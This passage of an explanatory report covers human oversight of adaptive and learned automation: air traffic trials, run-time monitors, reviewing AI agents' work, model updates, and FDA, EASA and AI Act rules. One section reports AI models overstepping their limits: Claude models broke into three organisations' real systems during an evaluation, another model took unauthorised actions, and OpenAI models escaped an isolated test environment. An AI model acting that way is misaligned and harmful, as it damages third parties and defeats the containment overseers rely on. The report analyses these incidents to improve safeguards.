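The safety failures are the most interesting result, because the assessors commented that both programs kept the aircraft apart throughout. Aircraft in the course must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, they clear an aircraft to climb to a level 1,000 feet below a crossing aircraft, instead of letting it climb through and expecting the other to have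 passed. The assessors counted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation in this way.

A test that only counted losses of separation would have given both programs a perfect score. It would also have been very weak evidence, since a program that lost separation in 63% of such simulations would still have a 5% chance of completing three without one. The instructors could judge the programs' methods as well as the outcomes, so they found problems that had not caused a loss of separation in 90 minutes of traffic.

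Because instructors' judgement is subjective, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 simulations, some controlled by human trainees and some by software. The rank correlation between instructors averaged 0.59, which is moderate agreement, and they were about as consistent when grading software as when grading people.

The method has not yet been tested on a learned agent. Hawk's developers read the assessors' comments and rewrote its rules to detect conflicts earlier, but nobody can edit a neural network so directly. An examination designed for people also relies on people being alike in many ways. An instructor who sees a trainee handle three difficult situations can assume that the trainee will cope with easier ones, but software might handle all three and then fail in a situation that no human would find difficult.

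The reports would still be useful to operators. A controller working with Hawk could learn from them that it reliably gets aircraft to their agreed exit levels, but that the controller needs to check what happens in each climb if no further instruction follows.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

In run-time assurance, an automatic monitor checks the system during use and switches to a simpler, proven controller before the system crosses a limit. The monitor only needs to determine whether the simpler controller could still keep the process safe, not predict what the learned component will do.

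Suppose a learned controller heats a tank whose contents must stay below 100°C. The fallback controller turns the heater off, but the temperature can still rise by up to 6 degrees afterward. The sensor can be wrong by 1 degree, and the tank can warm by another degree between readings. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback at 100 − 6 − 1 − 1 = 92°C.

But if the sensor reads 10 degrees too low, the monitor will switch too late. It also won't respond to a spoiled batch, because it measures only temperature. The method works best when the process has a safe state that is easy to reach. An aircraft in flight has no safe state as simple as turning off a heater. A fallback that hands control to a person is safe only if that person has time to act, which the driver in Tempe did not. Operators also need to see that the fallback has taken over and why, because they must decide whether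 to restart the learned controller.

Another kind of monitor compares two systems. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on "arguing machines", in which a person reviews only the cases where two independently trained systems disagree. If each system were wrong 2% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 4% of cases. The controller with 30 proposals an hour would then review about one an hour.

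Two systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, though. If the monitor shared half of the other system's errors, it would miss that half, and the controller might take the smaller number of alerts as a sign of good performance.

### Keeping results small enough to check

Dettling and colleagues suggest dividing the work into small automated units that a person directs. In railway control, "select the best rerouting strategy" is a poor unit because it combines several actions and trade-offs. "Identify the trains affected at this location during this period" is a better one because it has named inputs and a clear rule. A dispatcher could check the list against the timetable.

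This applies Fok and Weld's principle to the design of the task itself, but the person has more pieces to direct and more results to check, and pieces that are each correct can still fit together badly. Dettling and colleagues recognise the risk of overload and have not yet built or tested such a system.

A check on the result compares what happened with what was supposed to happen. It is often the operator's best check because it can catch a failure even when nobody foresaw the cause. But it comes too late for actions that can't be undone, such as releasing a chemical into a river. It also depends on how closely someone looks at the result, which is a particular problem with AI agents that do long tasks alone.

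### Reviewing the work of AI agents

People who delegate work to AI agents mostly review it afterwards. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Dhanorkar and others in which developers did little live monitoring of coding agents and relied more on later review. This is understandable, since watching an agent work defeats much of the purpose of delegating.

Wu and colleagues tested how well such reviews work by asking 20 regular users of AI agents to judge finished tasks, such as screening job applications or sorting news articles. Each task contained a mistake, either by the agent or in the instructions. In half of the sessions, participants could also open a diagram of the agent's steps. They judged the task correctly in 15 of the 23 sessions with the diagram and in seven of the 23 without it.

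| How participants reviewed the task | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both separately | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources with each other | 17 of 23 |

In three further sessions, participants showed no clear method, and none judged correctly. Those who looked only at the output often checked that it had the expected number of entries without reading them. Comparing sources included checking the output against the original request or rerunning one step to see whether it gave the same result.

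The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the structure of the work. When the agent swapped the destinations of the relevant and irrelevant articles, five of six participants noticed with the diagram and one of six without it. In another task, the agent read a list of existing customer reviews but did not use it to filter out duplicates. Only two of six participants noticed this with the diagram, and none of five without it.

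The participants chose their own method of review, so those who compared sources may have been more careful to begin with. Because every task contained a mistake, someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether the diagram also made people reject good work.

Reading an agent's own report saves the reviewer time, but the report may omit important details. When a session becomes too long, models condense their earlier steps into summaries. OpenAI acknowledges that a summary can omit why a fix failed, and an agent that has lost this information can't include it in its report.

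OpenAI's newer agents can keep notes throughout a session, but they write these notes themselves, so the notes are no more independent than their final reports.

A reviewer should compare the report with a record that the agent did not write. If an agent reports that it has updated 20 customer files, the database can show how many files changed. If it reports that the tests passed, the test program's log will show how many ran. Each comparison takes seconds, and software can do it.

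### When the facts given at delegation are wrong

These comparisons don't help much if the task began from a false premise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models reached the internet from another company's test environment and broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, as Anthropic's later assessment explains.

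As is normal for such tests, Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards against hacking that it includes in released versions. It judged their behaviour to be misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real, so the false premise does not excuse everything they did. The case also shows that a reviewer can learn little from an agent's reasoning if both have been given the same wrong fact. The commands for breaking into a server may be identical whether the break-in is an assigned task in a simulation or a possible crime against a real system.

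Searching the records afterwards was not fully reliable either. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts at first missed a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents. Even if all four were among the original 141,000, that is only about one incident per 35,000 transcripts, and a person spending ten minutes on each transcript would need almost 6,000 hours on average to find one.

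A connection test before the start would have taken far less of the operator's time. A small program inside the test environment tries to reach an outside address, and the agent starts only if the attempt fails. The program should not read the settings file, because that file may contain the same mistake as the instructions. Ideally, someone other than the person who set up the environment writes the program. One test covers every action the agent takes afterwards, as long as the connection does not change.

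A connection test at the start of the task would not have prevented every recent incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes Anthropic's cases from one at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions. That agent needed a limit on which systems it could reach. OpenAI also disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An initial test could have found that environment properly closed, so operators also need a monitor that runs throughout the task and cuts the connection if anything crosses the boundary.

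Operators of adaptive automation depend on similar facts at every hand-over. A controller might let an assistant route aircraft through a military area because both of their screens show it as inactive. If both screens rely on the same outdated message, their agreement doesn't confirm that the area is inactive. The controller can confirm its status by calling the military unit, which takes less time than checking every route the assistant will propose that afternoon.

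## Keeping the operator informed when the system changes

Operators also rely on what they have learned about the system from experience, such as which of its proposals need a second look. This knowledge goes out of date when the system changes. In September 2023, Tesla released a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Mohanty, Lim and Luther recount in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) that one driver's car then swerved towards the median of a highway at high speed, and the driver had to intervene. Several others reported similar problems, and there was widespread confusion about what had changed.

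A new version arrives on a particular day, but a system that keeps learning while in use may change slightly with every batch of data. A system that adapts to its user may also behave differently for two people in the same office.

Even a frozen model can become less accurate if the conditions of use change. Suppose a hospital's model correctly reads 95% of scans from an old scanner and 80% from a new one. While the new scanner produces 10% of the scans, the model is right 93.5% of the time. When the new scanner's share reaches 40%, the model is right only 89% of the time. For a doctor who reads 20 scans a day, the model's errors would rise from about 1.3 a day to 2.2, which is easy to miss.

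### When a better model makes the team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that people can perform worse after an update makes the model they use more accurate. In their online experiment, people judged whether objects on a production line were defective. They could accept a model's recommendation or work out the answer themselves, and with practice they learned which objects the model got wrong. When an update made the model more accurate but moved its mistakes to different objects, performance fell because people kept trusting it on objects where the old model had been reliable. Performance improved when the updated model stayed reliable on those objects.

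The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

Suppose developers run both models on the same 1,000 cases.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The compatibility score is 850 ÷ 900 = 0.944, only slightly above the score of about 0.93 that a new model would get if its errors were unrelated to the old one's. Of the new model's 70 errors, 50 are in cases where the operator had learned to trust the system.

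Suppose the operator knows exactly which 100 cases the old model gets wrong, handles those without the model and gets 90 of them right. Together they get 900 + 90 = 990 cases right. If the operator keeps the same habits after the update, the total falls to 850 + 90 = 940, although the model has improved. Once the operator has learned the new model's weak points, the total rises to 930 + 63 = 993. If the relearning causes 50 extra errors, the team needs about 17,000 more cases to make up for them.

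Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks. They propose a training objective that adds a penalty for new errors, for example by counting a mistake twice if the old model got that case right. This can reduce accuracy somewhat. But with a model that got 920 cases right, including all of the old 900, the team would still get 990 right from the first day and reach 992 with practice. In the long run, the team would get one fewer case right per 1,000, but the operator would avoid the 50 new errors.

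The score counts every case equally, so a model could score 0.999 and still make one new and very dangerous error. Developers should look at the new errors as well as the score.

### Do people notice an update?

Mohanty and colleagues found that people are poor at noticing when a model has changed, so operators may not adjust by themselves. They asked 252 people online to look for matches to American Civil War portraits, using face recognition software. Each person did eight searches, each with one of two models chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

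Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected from chance. They said it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had and in about 62% of the cases where it had not. Their judgments were this inaccurate even though the old model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20, and the screen showed the number of results from both searches. Participants relied mainly on how accurate each search had seemed.

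The portraits probably made the task harder, since a different face can change the results as much as a different model. Operators have the same difficulty, because no two traffic situations or patients are quite alike. Someone with years of experience might do better than a newcomer who has done eight searches, but most updates are subtler than this one.

People may also carry their trust over from the old version. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews evidence that reliance depends on earlier interactions and expectations as well as the model's accuracy. The display should therefore always show the current version. This also helps after an odd result, when an operator might wrongly suspect an update.

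### Adapting to one operator

An update that helps most users can still hurt some. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the training objective to individual users, so that a model could stay compatible with each person's experience while losing less accuracy. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

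However, separate models for each person make it harder for operators to share what they know about the system. A controller who tells the next shift that the assistant is good at arrival routes may be describing a version that only that controller uses.

The assistant can also adapt wrongly to refusals. If a busy controller refuses good proposals for lack of time, the assistant may stop making them, and the controller can't tell whether it has found nothing to propose or is withholding proposals because of earlier refusals. The operator should be able to see how the system has adapted, such as "route proposals reduced after 12 refusals", and undo the change.

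### Leaving the operational design domain

Developers test a system for a stated set of conditions, its operational design domain. In aviation, EASA uses that term only for the learned component and calls the whole system's conditions the operational domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the component's domain has to be more detailed and include the range and distribution of each input. Developers also use it to decide how the component should behave when it receives data unlike its training data. An aircraft could therefore fly in permitted weather while its camera supplies images unlike those the learned component was tested on.

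The simplest way to detect a departure is to compare each measured condition with its permitted range. Operators can immediately understand an alert about visibility or wind. But this check misses unfamiliar combinations, such as heavy rain with a low sun, if each condition is within its own range. A program can catch these by calculating how far the input lies from the training data, or by comparing several models and treating disagreement as a warning, but neither method gives the operator a reason for the warning.

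Methods that produce a score need a threshold. In an invented example, a system runs for 1,000 hours and is outside its domain for ten of them.

| Threshold | Departures caught | Departures missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
| High | 6 | 4 | 5 | 55% |

The low threshold catches three more departures than the high one but causes 45 more false alarms. It is the better choice if missing a departure does more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. False alarms also lead operators to ignore real alarms, so their harm goes beyond a few wasted seconds. A system can use both thresholds, alerting the operator at the high one and sending cases between the two to a specialist.

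"Visibility 450 m, limit 500 m: distance advice unreliable, keep spacing manually" is a better alert than "Outside design domain" because the operator doesn't have to work out what it means for the task. A forecast is better still because it gives the operator time to prepare. For example, if visibility is 1,500 metres and falling by 200 metres a minute, the system can alert the operator five minutes before visibility reaches the limit. If a fallback controller will take over at that point, the alert should include this.

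Slow drift may never trigger such an alert, because each input looks normal by itself. The developer or employer has to compare recent inputs with the training data, and recent advice with outcomes once they are known. The operator needs to know the result, for example that the model now misreads one scan in five from the new scanner.

### Advance change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under this rule, a manufacturer that regularly retrained a device would have to apply regularly. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer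 can make the changes it covers without applying again, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

The current edition of FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their expected benefits and risks.

FDA's December 2024 edition includes an example of intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's condition becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity, the share of real episodes that set off the alarm, stays within a set margin of the original. FDA gives no figures, but suppose the original sensitivity is 95% and the margin is two percentage points. The updated software could miss 20 more episodes in every 1,000.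 Nurses would quickly notice fewer false alarms but would be unlikely to notice the extra misses unless told.

The comparison with the original device is important because if each update's sensitivity only had to come within two percentage points of the previous version's, five updates could lower it from 95% to 85%.

A plan doesn't allow every change. If the retrained monitor could also predict instability before it began, the manufacturer would need a new application to add that use. Similarly, the maker of software that analyses skin lesions can extend it to smartphones that meet the plan's camera specifications, but can't use the plan to release a version for patients. A manufacturer that departs from the planned test method will probably need a new application even for a listed change, and it may not release an update that fails the planned tests. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts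 Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum also assumes that the device's intended use stays the same throughout.

The law requires device labelling to contain adequate directions for use, and FDA can require further labelling for a device that changes under a plan. It can also require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan. FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the device's current performance and the supporting data, and how users will learn about changes. It should leave out planned changes that the user's version does not yet contain.

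FDA also asks manufacturers whether users can read the labelling before an update or opt out of the update, how the version will appear beside the device's results, and whether there are criteria for restoring an earlier version. It doesn't prescribe the answers, so a nurse could still start a shift with a monitor that was updated overnight and find that nobody on the ward has opened the document explaining the change.

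These rules are still developing. In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising this guidance is a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting guidance on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices and monitor them in use.

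### Learning in service in medicine and aviation

A change plan can cover updates that software makes automatically, which FDA also calls continuous learning. FDA will consider such plans and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change. Updates may also differ between hospitals or patients. A doctor who works at two hospitals could then use two versions of what looks like the same device, so the labelling should describe site-specific changes.

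Aviation is more restrictive, since the FAA requires new safety assurance for each retrained version. Evidence for one version provides little assurance about a model that has since retrained itself in flight. EASA's "learning assurance" approach requires developers to show with sufficient confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Werner and colleagues expected the first industry standards for certifying AI in aviation, ED-324 and ARP6983, in 2026.

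This difference makes practical sense because a hospital eventually learns the correct diagnosis for many patients, so it can check whether an update has helped. Near-collisions are so rare that an airline could operate a worse collision-avoidance model for years without finding out. Separate versions also make it easier to keep pilots informed, because each has a date and a fixed behaviour that a notice can describe.

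A system that learns continuously has no such date. Its developer could collect the changes and release them at set intervals, or run the model daily on a fixed set of cases and notify operators when its answers have changed by more than an agreed amount.

### What a change notice should contain

A notice should tell operators how the system's behaviour has changed and what to do about it. Details of the new model's architecture or training can go to engineers. The example below is for an invented air traffic assistant.

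| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and start | 4.2, from 06:00 on 3 March |
| New behaviour | Proposes descents about two minutes earlier for arrivals from the north |
| New errors | Descents for propeller aircraft in strong tailwinds: wrong in 6 of 100 tests, up from 1 |
| Errors removed | Routes near closed military areas: wrong in 1 of 100 tests, down from 8 |
| Limits and authority | No change |
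| Action | Check every proposed descent for a propeller aircraft with a tailwind above 40 knots |
| Evidence | Both versions tested on the same recorded traffic; simulator trial with 12 controllers |
| Problems | Report to the shift supervisor, who can restore version 4.1 |

The new errors are the most important entry, and they don't show up in an overall accuracy figure. Developers can find them by running both versions on the same cases, which also gives the compatibility score. Developers then have to look for something the errors have in common that operators can recognise, such as propeller aircraft. If the new errors are scattered at random, a warning won't help much, so developers should try to remove them by retraining the model, or the employer should have operators check more of the proposals.

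Operators should get notice of a change before their shift starts. Someone returning from leave needs a single notice comparing the current version with the last one they used, because a later update may have reversed an earlier one.

### When to retrain operators and repeat trials

Not every update justifies a day in the simulator. The table suggests how the response could depend on what changed.

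| Change | For operators | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on all reference cases | Entry in the version history | Automated comparison |
| Fewer errors and no new ones | Short notice | Automated comparison |
| New errors in familiar cases, or a different alarm threshold | Notice and practice on those cases | Small trial with operators |
| New task, authority, users or rule for switching tasks | Full training | Full trial, as for a new system |

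Bansal and colleagues' experiment is the main reason to include people in the tests, because the more accurate model would have passed any test of the model alone. The FDA similarly asks manufacturers whether testing on stored data is enough or whether users need to try the device.

Operators can't always learn about new errors on the job. If an update introduces an error that appears once in 200 proposals, an operator who handles 30 proposals a day will encounter it about once a week and may not recognise it every time. The operator would need more than three months to encounter it ten times, while a simulator can show ten examples in an hour.

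A trial of an update should start on the operators' first day with the new version. In the example of 1,000 cases, the team went from 990 right answers to 940 and then, with practice, to 993. Researchers who let operators practise for a month before measuring would report a small improvement and miss the drop. If they measure the drop too, the employer can plan for it, for example by scheduling extra staff or requiring more checks during the first weeks.

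## What regulators require operators to be shown

The European certification specifications for large aeroplanes require cockpit equipment, learned or not, to be "predictable and unambiguous" in any behaviour that matters to the crew's work. The crew must also be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. The US rule is almost identical. A learned trigger that reassigned tasks at moments pilots could not foresee would have trouble meeting these requirements. Neither rule mentions explanations or the reassignment of tasks during a flight, and regulators are still writing the rules that do.

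### What is binding and what is still a draft

EASA has set out its scheme for AI in three documents since 2024.

| Document | Date | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | The same kinds of system, in the form of specifications | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 |
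| Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that run with little or no human involvement | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 |

In Issue 2, EASA warns that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance. EASA can still refer to it when certifying a particular product, so one manufacturer may have to meet objectives that are not binding on others.

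NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is the first step towards general rules. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. Such specifications normally become binding only when EASA applies them to a product it is certifying or when a regulation refers to them. EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules to amend, on matters from pilot licensing to ground handling.

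A second proposal, due in 2026 according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), is supposed to connect the specifications to those rules. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had released neither this proposal nor its responses to comments on the first. Until these rules are in force, pilots who work with a learned component will get whatever information its manufacturer and EASA agree on for that product.

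### Levels based on what the person does

EASA classifies AI systems by the role they leave to the person. Issue 2 had three levels, and the agency's 2026 documents add a Level 0 below them. The table uses EASA's main levels and the sublevels listed in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The descent example is invented.

| Level | The person's role | What the AI does during a descent |
|---|---|---|
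| 0 | Has no direct contact with the AI | Processes wind data for another system |
| 1A | Makes every decision, using the AI's information | Displays the predicted path |
| 1B | Makes every decision, with the AI's advice | Recommends when to start down |
| 2A | Sets the goal and oversees the AI's actions | Flies the descent the pilot has chosen |
| 2B | Works with the AI towards a shared goal and can override it | Starts down early and takes over routine tasks while the pilot deals with a storm |
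| 3A | Steps in if needed, for example after an alert | Flies the descent without continuous supervision |
| 3B | Has no part in the operation | Flies the descent alone |

An adaptive system may not fit into one row. CODA, for example, has much less authority in Manual mode than in Proactive-Strong. If developers classified it by the mode it uses most, they could understate what the controller needs to see at busy times. It would be safer to classify it by the greatest authority it can take.

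The distinction between 2A and 2B is also hard to apply. In Issue 2, a 2A system follows a division of tasks set in advance and gives the person feedback on what it does. With a 2B system, the person and the AI share an awareness of the situation and can change the division of tasks as they work. CODA moves tasks in real time but by rules fixed in advance, so its developers could argue for either. The choice matters because only the definition of 2B includes shared awareness, which would give a developer who wanted less work a reason to choose 2A.

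### Explanations for operators and for specialists

Issue 2 covers explanations in two chapters. "Operational explainability" is part of human factors and concerns the person using the system. "Development and post-ops explainability" is part of AI assurance and serves engineers, certifiers and post-event investigators. The evidence on internal inspection supports a similar division of work.

Issue 2 asks developers to give operators clear explanations, with a level of detail that suits the task, the situation and the operator's expertise. Developers also have to decide when to show an explanation, based on how urgent the situation is, and let the operator ask for more. The explanation should help the operator judge whether the system's decision is appropriate.

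Suppose a learned system recommends that an aircraft descend five minutes early. The pilot might see "Descend now: tailwind 30 knots above forecast", with the expected height at the next waypoint. The pilot can check the wind against another instrument and the height against the air traffic control clearance. An engineer later investigating why the system gave so much weight to the wind needs the recorded inputs, the software version and perhaps an attribution, none of which would help the pilot decide whether to descend.

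Issue 2 also calls for monitoring whether the inputs stay within the operational design domain and for indicating confidence in the output. Users should receive training in what to do when either monitor raises a warning. This training is important because, in the experiments with confidence labels, the labels helped little when people had no good response to a low-confidence label.

EASA does not require a trial to show that users reject a minimum share of wrong advice. A developer could therefore present evidence that pilots find an explanation clear and useful. In the vehicle experiments, however, explanations often made people accept more correct advice without helping them catch errors. The requirement that users can judge the decision would be much stronger if EASA tied it to the correct rejection rate.

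### Shared awareness, task allocation and override

For systems that work with people as partners, Issue 2 asks developers to ensure that the system can form its own representation of the situation, support the user's awareness of it and help maintain a shared understanding. The system should also be able to ask the user to cross-check a decision and to accept a change in who does which task. In an abnormal situation, it should share its diagnosis, its proposed solution and the expected consequences.

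For example, an assistant on an aircraft with a fuel leak might display "Left tank losing 40 kg a minute. Close the fuel cross-feed and divert to Lyon. Expected fuel on landing: 1,900 kg." A pilot who has just seen the gauge fall by only 10 kg a minute can challenge the diagnosis before discussing the diversion. This display is more useful than a recommendation with a confidence percentage because the pilot can check each part against the aircraft.

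These objectives leave out much of what a controller needs when a task is about to be reassigned. They set no minimum veto window, and they don't explicitly require the display to show who or what will take over the task, or what happens if the controller does nothing. CODA's five-second window could have met a general request for a workable override, although participants in the last workshop found it much too short.

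In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA recognises that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Asking this would have exposed the problem with Uber's one-second pause. But this is only a suggestion for early discussions with applicants, and getting a sound answer depends on the authority having enough human factors expertise to challenge them.

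### How the drafts go further

NPA 2025-07 covers only systems that assist or work with people. According to EASA statements in Halldale's article, the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be and does not allow safety-related systems to learn during operation. Developers have to train new versions separately and introduce them through a controlled process.

According to Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA has also moved over-reliance from its ethics assessment to its human factors requirements, while loss of skill remains an ethics objective. The move makes sense because designers can influence over-reliance through displays and test it in a simulator. The same is true of loss of skill, but it takes much longer to measure.

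Proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to Level 3. At that level, EASA explains, the user may be remote or absent during the operation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two new forms of oversight: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system monitors in place of a person.

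A remote supervisor relies heavily on the alert, which has to come early enough to act on. The display has to show the aircraft's condition, its current plan and the time left before the alert becomes urgent, because the supervisor has not been following the flight.

Delegated oversight removes the operator's display. It could work well for a simple limit, such as keeping a drone inside a fenced area. For harder decisions, the overseeing system may make the same errors as the system it oversees, and someone on the ground still has to learn that something went wrong.

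### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act (2024), the EU's general law on AI, classifies some uses as high-risk, including certain safety components in critical infrastructure. Article 13 covers what the provider, usually the developer, has to tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 14 covers human oversight while the system is in use.

Under Article 13, the deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to include:

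- the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances that could make it unsafe;
- where applicable, what the system can provide to explain its output;
- changes that the provider planned in advance, much as in the medical device plans described earlier;
- the oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs.

Most of this information goes to the organisation and may never reach the operator. For example, a grid company could receive a 200-page manual with a warning on page 140 that forecasts are unreliable during ice storms. The provider would have disclosed the limit, but the night operator would need to see the warning on screen when ice is forecast. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This should make the company pass on such warnings,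 but the article doesn't specify how.

Article 14 addresses the operator's work more directly. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant abilities and limits, monitor it, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

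Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. The students in the vehicle experiments knew that the advice was imperfect and still missed many of its errors. A stop button can also be a weak safeguard. Stopping a grid controller halfway through moving power between two lines may leave one of them overloaded, so the operator needs to know what state the network will be in after the stop. Article 14 calls for a halt in a safe state, but some processes have no such state until the designer creates one.

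Both articles are in the law but do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their application dates in July 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), the high-risk requirements will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts these delays at 16 and 12 months, respectively. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses covered by the December 2027 date.

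In aviation, regulators must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including these two articles, into account when they adopt certain rules for AI safety components. The 2026 amendment adds this duty to seven more articles of the basic aviation regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). When an airline's pilots will get better explanations therefore depends on when EASA and the European Commission finish the aviation rules, not on the dates above.

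### Nuclear plants, ships and weapons

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires control rooms to reflect current human factors principles. Its staff review the displays using the guidelines in NUREG-0700, last revised in 2020, which cover automation displays, modes, levels of automation and adaptive automation. Applicants don't have to follow the guidelines and can propose another way to meet the regulations. Under NUREG-0711, reviewers also examine how the applicant has divided functions between people and machines. The two documents give more attention to the division of tasks than the AI Act does, but they were not written for learned models. O'Hara and Higgins also found that the research behind them leaves many details of adaptive displays unresolved.

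The International Maritime Organization scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in January 2032. In 2023, a working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. This makes clearer who is in charge than the other schemes do, but it does not specify how a master ashore can tell in time that intervention is necessary, especially if one person is responsible for several ships.

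The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

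This does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government explained that human judgement does not necessarily require manual control of the weapon. A commander could exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where and when a defensive system may fire at incoming missiles. The operator then needs to know if the situation no longer matches the conditions the commander assumed, for example because a civilian aircraft has entered the area.

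### What each text asks for

The table compares the main requirements. The maritime row covers only the 2023 principles for the master's role. "None specified" means the text or principles contain no requirement of that kind for the operator's display.

| | Internal computation | Intent | Reasons | Task allocation | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 2 | For engineers, certifiers and investigators | Proposed solution and expected consequences, for partner systems | An explanation that helps the user judge the output | Feedback on actions; changes during work at Level 2B | None specified |
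| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | None specified | None specified | Enough to interpret the output | Oversight measures, described to the deployer | Provider's identity and information on logs |
| US nuclear guidelines | Nothing specific to learned models | What the automation is doing | Enough to monitor the automation | Modes, levels and adaptive changes | Staff roles, reviewed before approval |
| Maritime principles | None specified | None specified | None specified | Means for the master to intervene | A human master for every ship |
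| US defence directive | Auditable methods and data for relevant staff | System status | None specified | Procedures for switching functions on and off | Duties of commanders and operators |

None of the regulators requires operators to be shown the model's internal computation. The larger gap is in showing operators who is accountable for a task after it is reassigned. Regulators mostly settle accountability in licences, manuals and organisation charts, which works while the division of tasks is stable. With adaptive automation, a controller may be responsible for a task at 14:00 and have handed it over by 14:02. An organisation chart doesn't show whether the controller still has a duty to monitor it.

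### How much the word "appropriate" leaves open

EASA's 2026 paper calls for explanations that are "fit for the safety and operational context". Article 13 requires an appropriate type and degree of transparency, and the defence directive requires appropriate human judgement. All three wordings allow the requirements to vary by task. A radio frequency suggestion needs less explanation than a proposed descent through another aircraft's level, so a single rule for both would require too much text for the frequency suggestion or provide too little protection for the descent.

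But two developers can interpret the same phrase very differently. One might display "Climb recommended because of traffic", while the other might show the conflicting aircraft, the expected distance between the two aircraft and the time left to refuse the recommendation. Both could call their explanation appropriate, and a certifier would have no numerical criterion for rejecting the first.

Regulators could keep the flexible wording and require each developer to define a test for the task. For an air traffic assistant, the developer might have to show that at least 95% of trained controllers, while handling normal traffic, need no more than five seconds to identify the owner of a task, the next transfer and the way to stop it. A second test would measure how much of the assistant's wrong advice they reject. The figures would differ for a ship or a reactor, but the developer would have to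 justify them before seeing the results.

### The dispute over cost and feasibility

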